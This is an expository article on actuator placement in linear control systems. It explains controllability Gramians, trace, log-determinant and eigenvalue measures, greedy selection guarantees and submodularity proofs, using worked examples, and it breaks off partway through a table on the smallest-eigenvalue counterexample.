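# Actuator placement and the submodularity of Gramian-based measures of controllability

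## Choosing where to apply control: the problem and its vocabulary

Actuator placement is a problem in control theory, the study of how inputs can steer a system that changes over time. The task is to choose the points, called actuators, where an outside input acts on the system. An actuator could be a heater in a room, a converter station on a power grid, or a person in a social network whom a campaign can reach. There are usually more candidate points than a designer can use, so the designer needs a way to score a set of actuators and a way to search for a set that scores well. Many scores come from one matrix, the controllability Gramian, which describes how much effort it takes to bring the system to each of its possible states. Some of these scores are submodular, meaning they have diminishing returns as actuators are added. For those, a designer who adds the best remaining actuator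 at each step gets a set whose score is provably close to the best possible.

### The linear model

Consider a building with several rooms. Each room loses heat to the outdoors, exchanges heat with its neighbours, and gains heat from whatever is running inside it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Decentralized and Distributed Temperature Control via HVAC Systems in Energy Efficient Buildings*, write the heat balance of room i as

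C_i dT_i/dt = (T_o − T_i)/R_i + Σ_j (T_j − T_i)/R_ij + c m_i (T_s − T_i) + Q_i

Here T_i is the room's temperature, T_o is the outdoor temperature, C_i is the room's heat capacity, and R_i and R_ij are the thermal resistances of the walls to the outside and to neighbour j. The third term describes ventilation, where air at temperature T_s arrives at rate m_i and c is the specific heat of air. Q_i is heat from any other source. Q_i enters the equation linearly, but the airflow m_i multiplies the room's temperature T_i, and a linear model cannot include this product.

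So drop the ventilation, let Q_i be an electric heater, and measure each temperature as a deviation from the level at which the building settles under steady heating. (A negative input then means turning a heater down.) The equations for all the rooms together take the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

The state x lists the n numbers that describe the system at a given moment, here the temperatures. The vector u lists the inputs, the matrix A describes how the components influence one another, and the matrix B describes where the inputs enter. *Analyzing Occupancy-Driven Thermal Dynamics in Smart Buildings* (2019) models real teaching rooms in this form. Each input acts through one column of B, so selecting actuators means selecting columns of B, as *Minimal Actuator Selection for Linear Time Invariant Systems* (2026) points out. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*,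 instead count every node that receives a signal directly as an actuator, so one column may hold several. Counting one actuator per column better suits selection problems.

Few real systems are linear, but many behave almost linearly near a resting point. Liu and Barabási's example is a stick balanced on a palm. The exact equation of motion contains the sine and cosine of the stick's angle, but near the upright position it reduces to a linear equation in which the tip accelerates in proportion to its horizontal distance from the hand. Conclusions drawn from the linear equation hold only near the point around which the modeller linearized.

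A system is *controllable* if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. A system can fail to be controllable even when the input reaches every component. In a star-shaped network where one hub drives two leaves that have no dynamics of their own, a signal at the hub moves both leaves in a fixed proportion, so no signal can set them independently.

### Control energy and the Gramian

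Controllability is a yes-or-no property, and a controllable network can still take too much energy to steer in practice. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) describes a chain of n nodes in which each node passes half its value to the next at every time step and the input enters at the first node. The chain is controllable at any length, but the energy needed to reach the hardest state at unit distance is 4 to the power n − 1, or 262,144 for ten nodes.

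*Control energy* is the integral of the squared input over time, ∫ |u(t)|² dt (in discrete time, a sum). It represents physical energy in electrical and mechanical systems, and *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) extends it to biological and social systems, where it represents effort. Because the input is squared, a short, strong push takes more control energy than a long, gentle one with the same total.

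To see where the Gramian comes from, give a single actuator b one sharp kick and watch what happens. The state follows the path exp(At)b, where exp(At) is the matrix that carries a state forward by a time t. If A is stable, meaning that disturbances die away without help, the path returns to zero. The Gramian accumulates the path's products with itself, over all time and all actuators:

W = ∫ exp(At) BB' exp(A't) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

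(The prime denotes the transpose.) For an unstable system the integral diverges, and one stops it at a finite horizon instead.

In practice nobody has to evaluate the integral. Lall, in *Controllability and state transfer*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the short route. The derivative of the integrand is A times the integrand plus the integrand times A'. Integrate both sides from zero to infinity. The left side becomes 0 − BB', since the integrand starts at BB' and decays to nothing, and the right side becomes AW + WA'. Hence

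AW + WA' + BB' = 0

This is the Lyapunov equation, a set of linear equations in the entries of W that has exactly one solution when A is stable.

The Gramian W matters because x'W⁻¹x is the least control energy that brings the system from rest to the state x. If M is the operator that maps an input history to the final state it produces, and M* is its adjoint, then W = MM*. The input u* = M*W⁻¹x reaches x, because Mu* = MM*W⁻¹x = x, and its energy is x'W⁻¹x. Any other input that reaches x must equal u* plus some v with Mv = 0. This v is orthogonal to u*, since the inner product of M*W⁻¹x with v equals that of W⁻¹x with Mv, which is zero. By Pythagoras, the other input's energy is x'W⁻¹x plus the energy of v. Stanford University's *Controllability and Observability* (2001) derives the same bound with a projection operator.

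The argument works for any horizon, with W integrated up to that horizon. A longer horizon adds to the integral and lowers the energy needed to reach a state, so the infinite-horizon Gramian gives a lower bound on that energy. The states reachable with at most one unit of energy fill an ellipsoid whose axes point along the eigenvectors of W (the directions that W stretches without turning) and whose semi-axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues.

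Two identical rooms make this concrete. Choose units so that A has −2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, and put one heater in the first room, b = (1, 0). Solving the Lyapunov equation gives

W₁ = (1/24) × [7, 2; 2, 1]

with a semicolon between rows. To end with the first room one degree warmer and the second unchanged costs 8 units of energy. To end with the second room one degree warmer and the first unchanged costs 56, because the heat has to pass through a room that must finish where it began.

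### Gramians add

Now put a heater in the second room as well. There is no need to solve the problem afresh. The product BB' is the sum of the products bb' over the columns of B, and the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. So for any set S of actuators,

W_S = Σ W_i, over the actuators i in S

Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014) build on this identity in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*. By symmetry, the second heater's Gramian is (1/24) × [1, 2; 2, 7], and the two Gramians sum to (1/24) × [8, 4; 4, 8]. With both heaters, warming either room alone by one degree requires 4 units of control energy.

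Because the Gramians add, a designer with M candidate actuators can solve one Lyapunov equation for each, then add the relevant solutions to get the Gramian of any combination. Each actuator's matrix W_i is positive semidefinite, meaning x'W_i x is never below zero, so adding an actuator never increases the minimum energy needed to reach a state.

Energies, however, do not add. Warming only the second room takes 56 units of energy with the first heater, 8 with the second, and 4 with both, and no simple rule gives the third number from the first two. The Gramian is a sum over actuators, but most of the questions people ask about it involve its inverse, determinant or eigenvalues. Nearly all the difficulty of actuator selection comes from computing these quantities from the sum.

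### Five measures of steering capacity

Steering capacity means how far, and in how many directions, a set of actuators can move a system for a given control energy. The Gramian fully describes this capacity, but designers can't rank actuator sets directly by a matrix, so they reduce it to a single number in one of five common ways.

| Measure | Formula | What a designer gains by improving it |
|---|---|---|
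| Trace measure | tr(W), to maximize | A strong total response, in whatever directions it falls |
| Log-determinant measure | log det W, to maximize | A large volume of states within reach of one unit of energy |
| Average control energy | tr(W⁻¹), to minimize | A low mean cost of reaching a random state |
| Worst-case measure | smallest eigenvalue of W, to maximize | A cheaper hardest direction |
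| Rank | rank(W), to maximize | More dimensions within reach, at any cost |

The trace of W is the sum of its eigenvalues and equals the total squared response when each actuator in turn receives a unit impulse. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and its square root is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid of states reachable with one unit of energy. Reaching a target drawn at random from all states at unit distance takes tr(W⁻¹)/n energy on average. The hardest target at that distance takes energy equal to one divided by the smallest eigenvalue. Pasqualetti and colleagues adopt this worst-case criterion, and *Optimal Actuator Design across Ranks and Control Horizons* (2026) still takes it as its objective. *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013) notes that W has the same rank as the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B], whose rank decides controllability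 in Rudolf Kalman's classical test. The system is controllable when this rank is n.

Three of the five measures break down when the system is not controllable. The log determinant falls to minus infinity, the average control energy becomes infinite, and the smallest eigenvalue is zero, whether the actuators fail to reach one dimension of the state space or fifty. A common remedy is to assume *base actuators*, which are already in place and make the system controllable on their own. The designer then chooses which actuators to add.

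### The selection problem and greedy selection

*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical selection problem as choosing k of M candidate actuators to optimize a chosen measure of W_S. A different problem is to find the fewest actuators that make a system controllable, regardless of the quality of control.

Trying every combination is practical only for small M. Summers and colleagues consider a simplified model of the European power grid with 74 nodes, where a high-voltage link could join any two nodes. That gives 2,701 candidate links and about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten of them.

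Whether a shortcut exists depends on the shape of the score. A *set function* f assigns a number to every subset of the candidates. It is *monotone* (increasing) if adding elements never lowers it. It is *submodular* if, whenever a set S lies inside a larger set T and s is a candidate outside T,

f(S ∪ {s}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {s}) − f(T)

An element adds no more to f when it joins the larger set than when it joins the smaller one. For example, a smoke detector covers less new ground as the tenth in a house than it would have as the first. A function is *supermodular* if the inequality is reversed, so that an element adds at least as much when it joins the larger set, as with parts that are useful only together. It is *modular* if both inequalities hold. Each element then makes a fixed contribution, and f(S) is a constant plus the sum of the contributions of the elements in S.

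The trace measure is modular, since the trace of a sum is the sum of the traces. *The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems* (2025) concludes that one can therefore score each column of B separately and keep the k best. No other set of k columns gives a larger trace.

For scores that are not modular, the usual method is *greedy selection*. It starts with no added actuators, computes how much adding each candidate to the current set would improve the score, adds the one with the largest gain, and repeats until there are k. Choosing ten links on the European grid this way takes 26,965 evaluations. Greedy selection never revisits a choice, so it can miss the best set, but for monotone submodular functions there is a proven limit on how far its score can fall below the best possible.

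### A two-state example

The measures can disagree sharply, and a system with two states is enough to show it. Let A = −½I, where I is the identity matrix, so that each state decays by itself at the same rate. The Lyapunov equation becomes −W + BB' = 0, and W is simply the sum of bb' over the chosen actuators. There are three candidates:

b₁ = (3, 0), b₂ = (2.9, 0.1), b₃ = (0, 1)

The first two are strong and point in almost the same direction, while the third is weaker and points in a different one. With a budget of two, the scores are as follows.

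| Pair | Trace | Determinant | tr(W⁻¹) | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 17.42 | 0.09 | 193.6 | 0.005 |
| {1, 3} | 10 | 9 | 1.11 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 9.42 | 8.41 | 1.12 | 0.999 |

The trace measure selects the two near-duplicates. The determinant, the average control energy and the smallest eigenvalue all select {1, 3}, with {2, 3} a close second. Rank does not distinguish the pairs, because each makes the system controllable.

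Reaching the state (1, 0) takes the same energy, 0.11, with {1, 2} as with {1, 3}. Reaching (0, 1) takes about 193 with the first pair and 1 with the second, because the only way to move the second state with {1, 2} is to push hard on b₂ and cancel nearly all of the effect with b₁. The duplicates need less energy along their shared direction. The state (5.9, 0.1), which lies in that direction, takes 2 with {1, 2} and 3.88 with {1, 3}, so a designer who only ever needs to push that way would be right to choose by the trace.

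The determinant here is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two chosen vectors span, so even long vectors give a small determinant if they point in nearly the same direction. Kazma and Taha (2026), in *Connections Between Determinantal Point Processes and Gramians in Control*, describe such determinant scores as balancing the strength of each choice against the diversity among the choices.

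Greedy selection on the log determinant cannot start from an empty set in this example, because any single actuator leaves the determinant at zero and all three candidates tie at minus infinity. So suppose that base actuators already contribute the identity matrix to W. Adding b₁ multiplies the determinant by 10, b₂ by 9.42 and b₃ by 2, so greedy selection takes b₁ first. In the second round, b₂ would multiply the determinant by only 1.85, while b₃ would still double it, so greedy selection takes b₃. The drop in b₂'s contribution once b₁ is present is an example of diminishing returns. Under the trace measure, b₂ adds 8.42 in both rounds.

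How much this counts against the trace depends on how often real candidates resemble b₁ and b₂. The trace is appealing because the best set is trivial to find, and it is linked to energy by the inequality tr(W⁻¹)/n ≥ n/tr(W), which Pasqualetti and colleagues cite. But the inequality bounds the mean energy only from below. For the pair {1, 2}, the bound is 0.115 and the true mean is 96.8. They also warn that maximizing the trace does not ensure controllability and often leads to a poor choice when the worst-case energy matters. Summers and colleagues saw a milder version of the effect when choosing 7 actuators from 25 candidates on 10,000 random stable systems. The sets with the best trace had the largest top eigenvalues, but greedy selection on the log determinant or the average control energy did better, on average, on the small eigenvalues, which correspond to the directions that are hard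 to reach.

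## Before 2013: criteria without guarantees

By 1978, control engineers had ways to score a set of actuators with the Gramian, and specialists in combinatorial optimization had proved that greedy selection does well on submodular functions. These ideas stayed in separate literatures until around 2011, when researchers began to bring submodularity into control. Before that, engineers could compare the sets of actuators they had tried, but they could not say how far the best of those sets was from the best possible.

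### From a yes-or-no test to graded measures

The rank test for controllability dates from 1960, when Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* gave it for systems with a single input column b. The test requires the vectors b, Ab, …, Aⁿ⁻¹b to be linearly independent. One of the paper's examples fails it for every choice of b. The example has two components that decay at the same rate and do not interact, so the input always pushes the state along b, and no input affects the combination b₂x₁ − b₁x₂. The two-state example in the previous section has the same structure, which is why a single actuator always left the determinant at zero there.

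If the two decay rates differ by one part in a million, the system passes the test for controllability, although steering it would take enormous effort. Assif PK, Sheriff and Chatterjee (2019), in *Measure of Quality of Finite-Dimensional Linear Systems*, compare the engineer to a car buyer who test-drives each car to find out how well it handles.

Graded measures soon followed. *Actuator-Placement Considerations for the Control of Large Space Structures* (Lindberg, 1983) traces them to Kalman, Ho and Narendra, who proposed a weighted trace of the Gramian W. Johnson then considered the trace and determinant of W⁻¹. In 1972 Müller and Weber showed that the largest eigenvalue, trace and determinant of W⁻¹ are all members of a one-parameter family of measures.

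The power means of the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_n of W show how such a family works:

M_p = ((λ₁^p + … + λ_n^p)/n)^(1/p)

Lowering the exponent p gives more weight to the small eigenvalues, and so to the directions that are hard to reach. Here are the values for two pairs in the two-state example, the near-duplicates {1, 2} and the more diverse {1, 3}.

| Exponent p | Measure it corresponds to | {1, 2} | {1, 3} |
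|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trace measure | 8.71 | 5 |
| toward 0 | Log-determinant measure | 0.3 | 3 |
| −1 | Average control energy | 0.010 | 1.8 |
| toward −∞ | Worst-case measure | 0.005 | 1 |

When p ≤ 0, a single zero eigenvalue makes the mean zero, so Müller and Weber's three measures are zero for any uncontrollable system. Among Gramians with the same trace, all three measures are best when the eigenvalues are equal, so that moving the state a given distance takes the same energy in every direction. Assif PK and colleagues derive this from the theory of frames, which are spanning sets that can contain more vectors than a basis.

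All of these measures are based on the assumption that energy limits control. Lindberg describes an alternative by Viswanathan, Longman and Likins for inputs with a maximum strength. They fix a time T, find all the states from which such inputs can return the system to zero within T, and use the distance from zero to the nearest state outside that set as their measure. This suits a thruster with a hard limit on its force better than an energy measure does.

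### Placement by search and judgement

Much of the early demand for placement criteria came from spacecraft. On a rigid satellite, the positions of the actuators often make no theoretical difference to the control design, as Lindberg explains, but on a large flexible structure they do. For example, when a beam supported at both ends vibrates in its second mode, its midpoint stays still, so an actuator pushing there cannot damp that mode.

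Lindberg placed actuators on such a beam by optimizing approximate versions of the degree of controllability. Some of the solutions were what an engineer would have predicted, and others were surprising. A flexible structure has infinitely many modes but a model includes only a few, so an actuator that scores well on the modelled modes may also excite the others. Lindberg therefore combined the controllability score with a second one that measured this spillover.

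Van de Wal and de Jager (2001), in *A review of methods for input/output selection*, surveyed methods for choosing the number, place and type of actuators and sensors. They argued that the number of combinations calls for systematic methods to complement "intuition, experience, and physical insight". A heuristic search can find a good set, but nobody can tell whether a much better one remains without some knowledge of the score's structure, which was scarce at the time. Summers and colleagues cite the same review when they say that researchers had thought the Gramian measures led to difficult combinatorial problems.

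### The 1978 guarantee

In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved the bound on greedy selection that researchers later applied to actuator placement. They were thinking of problems such as where to open a limited number of facilities. The proof is short and does not rely on control theory.

Let f be a monotone submodular function, let S* be the best set of k elements, and let S_i be the set greedy selection has chosen after i steps. Let g_i = f(S*) − f(S_i) be the remaining gap. Adding the elements of S* to S_i one at a time produces a set that contains S*, so by monotonicity it scores at least f(S*). These additions, at most k of them, raise the score by at least g_i in total, so at least one of them raises it by at least g_i/k.

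That element joined a set that already contained S_i and perhaps other elements. By submodularity it would have added at least as much to S_i alone. So some candidate closes at least 1/k of the gap right away, and greedy selection, which takes the candidate with the largest gain, does at least as well. Hence

g_{i+1} ≤ (1 − 1/k) g_i

and after k steps

g_k ≤ (1 − 1/k)^k g_0

The fraction (1 − 1/k)^k is 0.25 for two choices and 0.349 for ten. It rises with k but stays below 1/e, about 0.368, because 1 − x is less than e^(−x) for every positive x. The lecture notes *Optimization of submodular functions* point out that ties for the largest gain can be broken in any way.

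A small example shows that the bound is exact for k = 2. Suppose a smoke detector at A covers four rooms, one at B covers four other rooms, and one at C covers two of A's rooms and two of B's. All three tie in the first round, so greedy selection may take C. A and B then each add only two rooms, so it finishes with six rooms out of a possible eight, and exactly a quarter of the gap remains.

The same argument applies when a designer can choose more than k elements. Each further step shrinks the gap by the same factor, so 2k greedy choices leave less than 1/e² (about 14 percent) of the original gap to the best set of k elements.

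The guarantee applies to the gain over the starting set. Summers and colleagues bound the gap between the greedy score and the optimum, divided by f(S*) − f(∅). The guarantee is often shortened to "at least 63 percent of the optimum", which is correct if the empty set scores zero. If the starting set scores 90 and the best set 100, the greedy score is at least about 96. If they score −20 and −10, it is at least about −13.7, and "63 percent of the optimum" has no useful meaning. If the starting set scores minus infinity, as the log determinant does for an uncontrollable system, the gap is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound, which is one reason to assume base actuators.

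Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied methods that can guarantee more than greedy selection by trying every possible starting set of q elements and completing each one greedily. With ten choices, their formula guarantees 65 percent of the possible gain for plain greedy selection (q = 0), 69 percent for q = 1 and 73 percent for q = 2. Each increase of one in q multiplies the computation by roughly the number of candidates, which was 2,701 in the European grid example. Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that no method with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

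For any fixed q, these shares fall toward 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, as the number of choices grows. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that no polynomial-time method (one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size) can guarantee more than that in general, unless P = NP. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Feige's limit applies even to coverage problems like the one with the smoke detectors. Some submodular functions are easier to maximize, such as the trace measure, which a designer can maximize exactly by sorting.

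These are worst-case results, and Summers and colleagues note that greedy selection often does much better in practice. But a designer can rely on the bound only after proving that the score is submodular. No such proof was available for the Gramian measures when a different approach to choosing actuators became famous.

### Counting driver nodes

In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how many nodes of a network must be driven with separate signals to control it fully. They called these driver nodes. Kalman's test is hard to apply directly because it requires the strength of every link, which is rarely known, and because finding the smallest set of driver nodes by brute force means testing up to 2^N − 1 combinations for a network of N nodes.

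To avoid the first problem, they used structural controllability, a concept from 1974. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of strengths for its existing links makes it pass Kalman's test. If one choice works, almost every choice does, and the exceptions are coincidences such as two strengths being exactly equal. The wiring diagram is therefore enough to determine whether a network is controllable for almost all link strengths.

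They solved the second problem with a *maximum matching*, the largest possible set of links in which no two share a starting node or an end node. A node is matched if one of these links points at it. Liu and colleagues proved that full control requires a separate signal at each unmatched node, plus a path from some signal to every matched node. In a chain, every link can belong to the matching, so only the first node needs a signal. In a star whose hub points at three leaves, the matching can include only one link, because all three start at the hub. The hub and two leaves remain unmatched, so the star needs three driver nodes out of four. Fast algorithms for maximum matching already existed, so the method worked on networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes.

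The star also helps to explain the main finding, that sparse networks whose nodes have very uneven numbers of links need the most driver nodes. Such networks contain many star-like pieces. Drivers made up 97 percent of the nodes in one map of gene regulation in yeast, 33 percent in the Texas power grid, 17 percent in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and 4 percent in a network of contacts within a consulting firm. Driver nodes also tended not to be the hubs.

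Liu and colleagues then shuffled the links at random. The share of drivers in the yeast network stayed at 97 percent when they kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, but fell to 8 percent when they kept only the total number of links. The share therefore depended far more on how many links each node had than on where those links led.

### Two objections

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) accepted the mathematics of Liu and colleagues' model but rejected its assumption that a node without incoming signals keeps its value forever unless the data include a link from the node to itself. Real components seldom behave like this. Proteins degrade, animals die, and a neuron without input returns to its resting level.

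Adding such decay changes the answer, because one signal is then enough for any network, provided that it enters at enough nodes. In the equations, a node's decay appears as a link from the node to itself, and these self-links form a matching that leaves no node unmatched. The result also follows directly from Kalman's test. If all the other links are removed, every node has a different decay rate, and the same signal enters every node, the system passes the test. Almost every system with the original links therefore passes too.

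Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that one signal could run a power grid neither reasonable nor practical, and took it as evidence that structural controllability was the wrong tool for the question. They conceded that ignoring decay can be sensible when control acts much faster than the nodes' own dynamics. For most purposes, though, they thought it more important to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable, and they suggested using the Gramian to find out.

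A two-node version of their proof shows why. Let two unconnected nodes decay at rates 1 and 1 + ε and receive the same signal. Each entry of the Gramian is 1 divided by the sum of the two relevant rates, and the mean energy tr(W⁻¹)/2 works out to

(2 + ε)³/ε²

This is 27 when ε is 1, about 926 when ε is 0.1, and about 81,000 when ε is 0.01. The system is controllable with one input in all three cases, so counting inputs does not distinguish between them. At ε = 0 the system becomes Kalman's uncontrollable example, and the energy is infinite.

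The other objection came from biology. In *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks* (2011), Franz-Josef Müller (not the Müller of the 1972 measures) and Andreas Schuppert compared laboratory results with the estimate that gene networks need about 80 percent of their nodes driven. They reported that experimenters had turned cells of one type into another by raising the activity of one to five genes, out of about 30,000. They suggested that genes act in such a coordinated way that a cell's possible states fill only a small part of the state space, with perhaps five to fifteen independent patterns of activity.

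Liu and colleagues replied that reprogramming requires less than full control. A cell type is a stable state to which the cell returns after small disturbances, and reprogramming moves the cell from one stable state to another. This doesn't require setting every gene independently. If all the leaves of a star network may move together, driving the hub is enough. They also conceded that the 80 percent figure partly reflected incomplete maps. If the true networks had ten times as many links, their formulas would put the figure below 11 percent.

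Later work favours the narrower question for cells. ASU News' *Is genetic reprogramming a game of "Guess Who?"* (2021) describes a study of 49 cell biology models, including models of cell death and cancer, in which forcing a few components guaranteed a chosen final state.

Cowan and colleagues showed that one modelling assumption can change the count of driver nodes from most of the network to a single input, and that the count does not measure effort. Müller and Schuppert showed that it is based on full control, which is not the goal of many users. Summers and colleagues cite the cell results when they call the count crude and sometimes misleading, and propose instead choosing the set of actuators that does best on a graded measure. In 2013, Pasqualetti and colleagues listed three such measures for networks: the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian, the trace of its inverse and its determinant,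 which Müller and Weber had studied four decades earlier. Barabási's own group also turned to energy, and in 2015 its *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* reported that the variation in energy between directions depends strongly on the number of driver nodes.

Graded measures address the first objection better than the second. The average control energy and the worst-case measure still include every direction in state space as a possible target. A designer who cares about only a few directions can weight the trace toward them, or compute x'W⁻¹x for specific target states x. Neither calculation describes a cell that moves between distant stable states, because the linear model holds only near one of them.

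### Leader selection

During this debate, starting in 2011, Andrew Clark, Radha Poovendran and their co-authors applied submodularity to the related problem of choosing leaders in a network with *consensus dynamics*. In such a network, each node keeps moving toward the values of its neighbours, except for a few leaders, which hold values that an operator sets. (Work on social networks calls nodes that never change their value stubborn agents.) In *Submodularity in Input Node Selection for Networked Systems*, Clark, Alomair and colleagues (2016) give the example of a flock of unmanned vehicles that an operator steers through a formation leader. Noise on the links keeps the followers slightly off target, and the operator wants to choose the leaders that minimize the mean squared error.

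Clark and his co-authors proved that this error is a supermodular function of the set of leaders. Adding a leader reduces the error by less when more leaders are already in place. Because of these diminishing returns, the 1978 guarantee applies to the reduction in error. The proof uses a connection between consensus and random walks in which a walker starts at a follower and moves along the links until it meets a leader. A new leader helps to the extent that walkers reach it before they reach an existing one, which happens less often as leaders are added.

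A line of five vehicles shows the effect. If each link is a one-ohm resistor, a follower's error is proportional to the electrical resistance between it and the leaders. With vehicle 1 as the only leader, the followers' resistances sum to 10, and adding vehicle 3 as a leader reduces the sum by 6.5, to 3.5. If vehicles 1 and 5 already lead, the sum is 2.5, and adding vehicle 3 reduces it by only 1.5.

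Greedy selection starts with vehicle 3, the best single leader, then adds vehicle 1 or 5, for a sum of 3.5. It cannot reach the best pair, {1, 4}, whose sum is 2.33, because it has already chosen vehicle 3. With a third leader, greedy selection reaches {1, 3, 5}, the best set of three. The starting set matters here too, because the error has no limit without a leader, so the guarantee covers only the leaders added after the first.

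Clark and his co-authors also proved that a graph-based index of controllability, related to structural controllability, is submodular in the set of leaders. These results showed that the 1978 theorem could be useful in control, but they did not establish whether Müller and Weber's measures are submodular. Turning a follower into a leader removes a state from the dynamics and so changes the matrix A. Actuator placement only adds columns to B and leaves A fixed, so it needs a different proof.

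## 2013 to 2014: proofs that some measures have diminishing returns

In 2013 and 2014, Tyler Summers, Fabrizio Cortesi and John Lygeros at ETH Zurich worked out which of the Gramian measures have diminishing returns. They proved that the trace measure is modular and that the log-determinant measure and the rank are submodular. They also found a small system in which the worst-case measure is neither submodular nor supermodular. They later withdrew a further claim, that the average control energy is supermodular. In their *Correction to "On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks"*, they write that the other main theorems are correct to the best of their knowledge. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith's 2026 survey of the field, *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, still lists the log determinant and the rank as submodular.

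All the proofs start from the fact that the Gramian W_S of a set of actuators S is the sum of the Gramians W_i of the actuators i in S.

### The trace measure

The result for the trace came first, in *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks*, and it covers every linear function of the Gramian. Let the rows of a matrix C be the directions in state space that a designer cares about. Then

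tr(C W_S C') = Σ tr(C W_i C'), over the actuators i in S

Each candidate adds tr(C W_i C') to the total, regardless of what else is in the set. Replacing a member of the set with a candidate from outside it that contributes more always raises the total, so sorting the candidates by contribution finds the best set, as it does for the plain trace.

The weights can change how the actuators rank. In the example of two identical rooms, the heaters tie when both rooms count equally, each contributing 8/24. If only the second room's temperature matters, the heater in the first room contributes 1/24 and the heater in the second contributes 7/24.

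*Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* also states that maximizing the trace effectively minimizes the average energy needed to move the system. This is too strong, because the near-duplicate pair in the two-state example has the highest trace and by far the highest mean energy. The paper also gives a better interpretation of the trace, as the system's mean squared response to white noise at its inputs.

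Because sorting takes so little computation, people still use the trace for large networks. *Open networks in discrete time* (2025) scores each node as if it were the only input and keeps the k best. When the network's spectral radius (the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A) is small, the paper replaces this calculation with a count of each node's links. Signals in such a network fade before they travel far, so a node's direct links account for most of the differences in the trace. The simulations suggest that this shortcut works when the spectral radius is below about 0.2.

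### The log determinant

Suppose a set *S* lies inside a larger set *T*, both sets make the system controllable, and *a* is a candidate outside *T*. The claim is that adding *a* to *S* increases log det *W_S* by at least as much as adding it to *T* increases log det *W_T*.

The two Gramians differ by D = W_T − W_S. This is the sum of the Gramians of the extra actuators, so it is positive semidefinite. The idea of the proof is to move gradually from the smaller Gramian to the larger one,

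W(γ) = W_S + γD, with γ running from 0 to 1

and to watch what happens to the gain from adding a:

g(γ) = log det(W(γ) + W_a) − log det W(γ)

At γ = 0 this is the gain from joining S, and at γ = 1 it is the gain from joining T. The matrices in between need not correspond to any real set of actuators, but they make g a smooth function of γ, so it is enough to show that its derivative is never positive.

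The derivative of log det X is tr(X⁻¹ dX/dγ), and both W(γ) + W_a and W(γ) change at the rate D. Hence

g'(γ) = tr(N D), where N = (W(γ) + W_a)⁻¹ − W(γ)⁻¹

The sign of N follows because inversion reverses the order of positive definite matrices. If P − Q is positive semidefinite, then so is Q⁻¹ − P⁻¹. This holds because x'Q⁻¹x is the maximum of 2x'y − y'Qy over all vectors y. Replacing Q with P cannot increase this expression for any y, so it cannot increase the maximum. In control terms, x'W⁻¹x is the least energy needed to reach x, and adding an actuator cannot increase it.

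So x'Nx is never positive. Because D is positive semidefinite, it is a sum of products dd', so tr(ND) is the sum of the terms d'Nd, none of which is positive. The gain therefore never rises as γ goes from 0 to 1, so the log determinant is submodular. It is also monotone, since adding a positive semidefinite matrix to W cannot lower the determinant.

A formula for the simplest case shows what an actuator's gain depends on. In the two-state example, where the Gramian of an actuator b is just bb', the determinant obeys

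det(W + bb') = det(W) × (1 + b'W⁻¹b)

The term b'W⁻¹b is the energy that the actuators already in place need to reach the state b. A new actuator therefore adds little if it pushes toward a state they can already reach with little energy. If the base actuators contribute the identity matrix, reaching b₂ = (2.9, 0.1) takes 8.42 units of energy before b₁ is added and 0.85 units after, so b₂ loses most of its value. Reaching b₃ = (0, 1) takes 1 unit in both cases, so b₃ keeps its full value.

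The same proof works for log det(C W_S C') if the rows of C are linearly independent. This version measures the volume of reachable outcomes only in the chosen directions. It partly answers the objection that graded measures treat every direction as a possible target, because a designer can drop the irrelevant directions and keep the guarantee.

### The rank

The range of W_S is the space of states that the actuators in S can reach at any cost, and the rank is its dimension. When an actuator a joins, the new range consists of all sums of a vector from the range of W_S and a vector from the range of W_a. The dimension of such a combined space is the sum of the two dimensions minus that of their overlap. The gain is therefore

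rank(W_S + W_a) − rank(W_S) = rank(W_a) − dim(range W_S ∩ range W_a)

The first term on the right does not depend on S, and the overlap never decreases as S grows, so the gain never increases.

Cortesi, Summers and Lygeros (2014), in *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics*, state this dimension formula for any two linear maps, but it fails for the identity matrix and its negative, whose sum has rank zero while the formula gives n. The formula holds for positive semidefinite matrices, the only kind that occurs here. Two such matrices cannot cancel each other, because x'(W_S + W_a)x is zero only if x'W_S x and x'W_a x are both zero.

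The rank is zero with no actuators, so the 1978 guarantee implies that if the best k actuators reach r dimensions, k actuators chosen greedily reach at least 63 percent of r. But rank doesn't measure how much effort it takes to reach those dimensions, which is why all three pairs in the two-state example had the same rank.

### The smallest eigenvalue

The log determinant is a concave function of the Gramian, which means that its value halfway between two matrices is at least the average of its values at the ends. Concavity resembles diminishing returns, so one might guess that every concave function of the Gramian is submodular. The smallest eigenvalue is concave too, and Summers and colleagues used it to show that the guess is wrong. Their system is

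A = [−8, 0, −2; 0, −2, −8; 7, 0, −3]

with three candidate actuators, each of which pushes one state. Solving the Lyapunov equations gives the following values when actuator 3 joins different sets.

| Set that actuator 3 joins | Smallest eigenvalue before | Smallest eigenvalue after | Gain |
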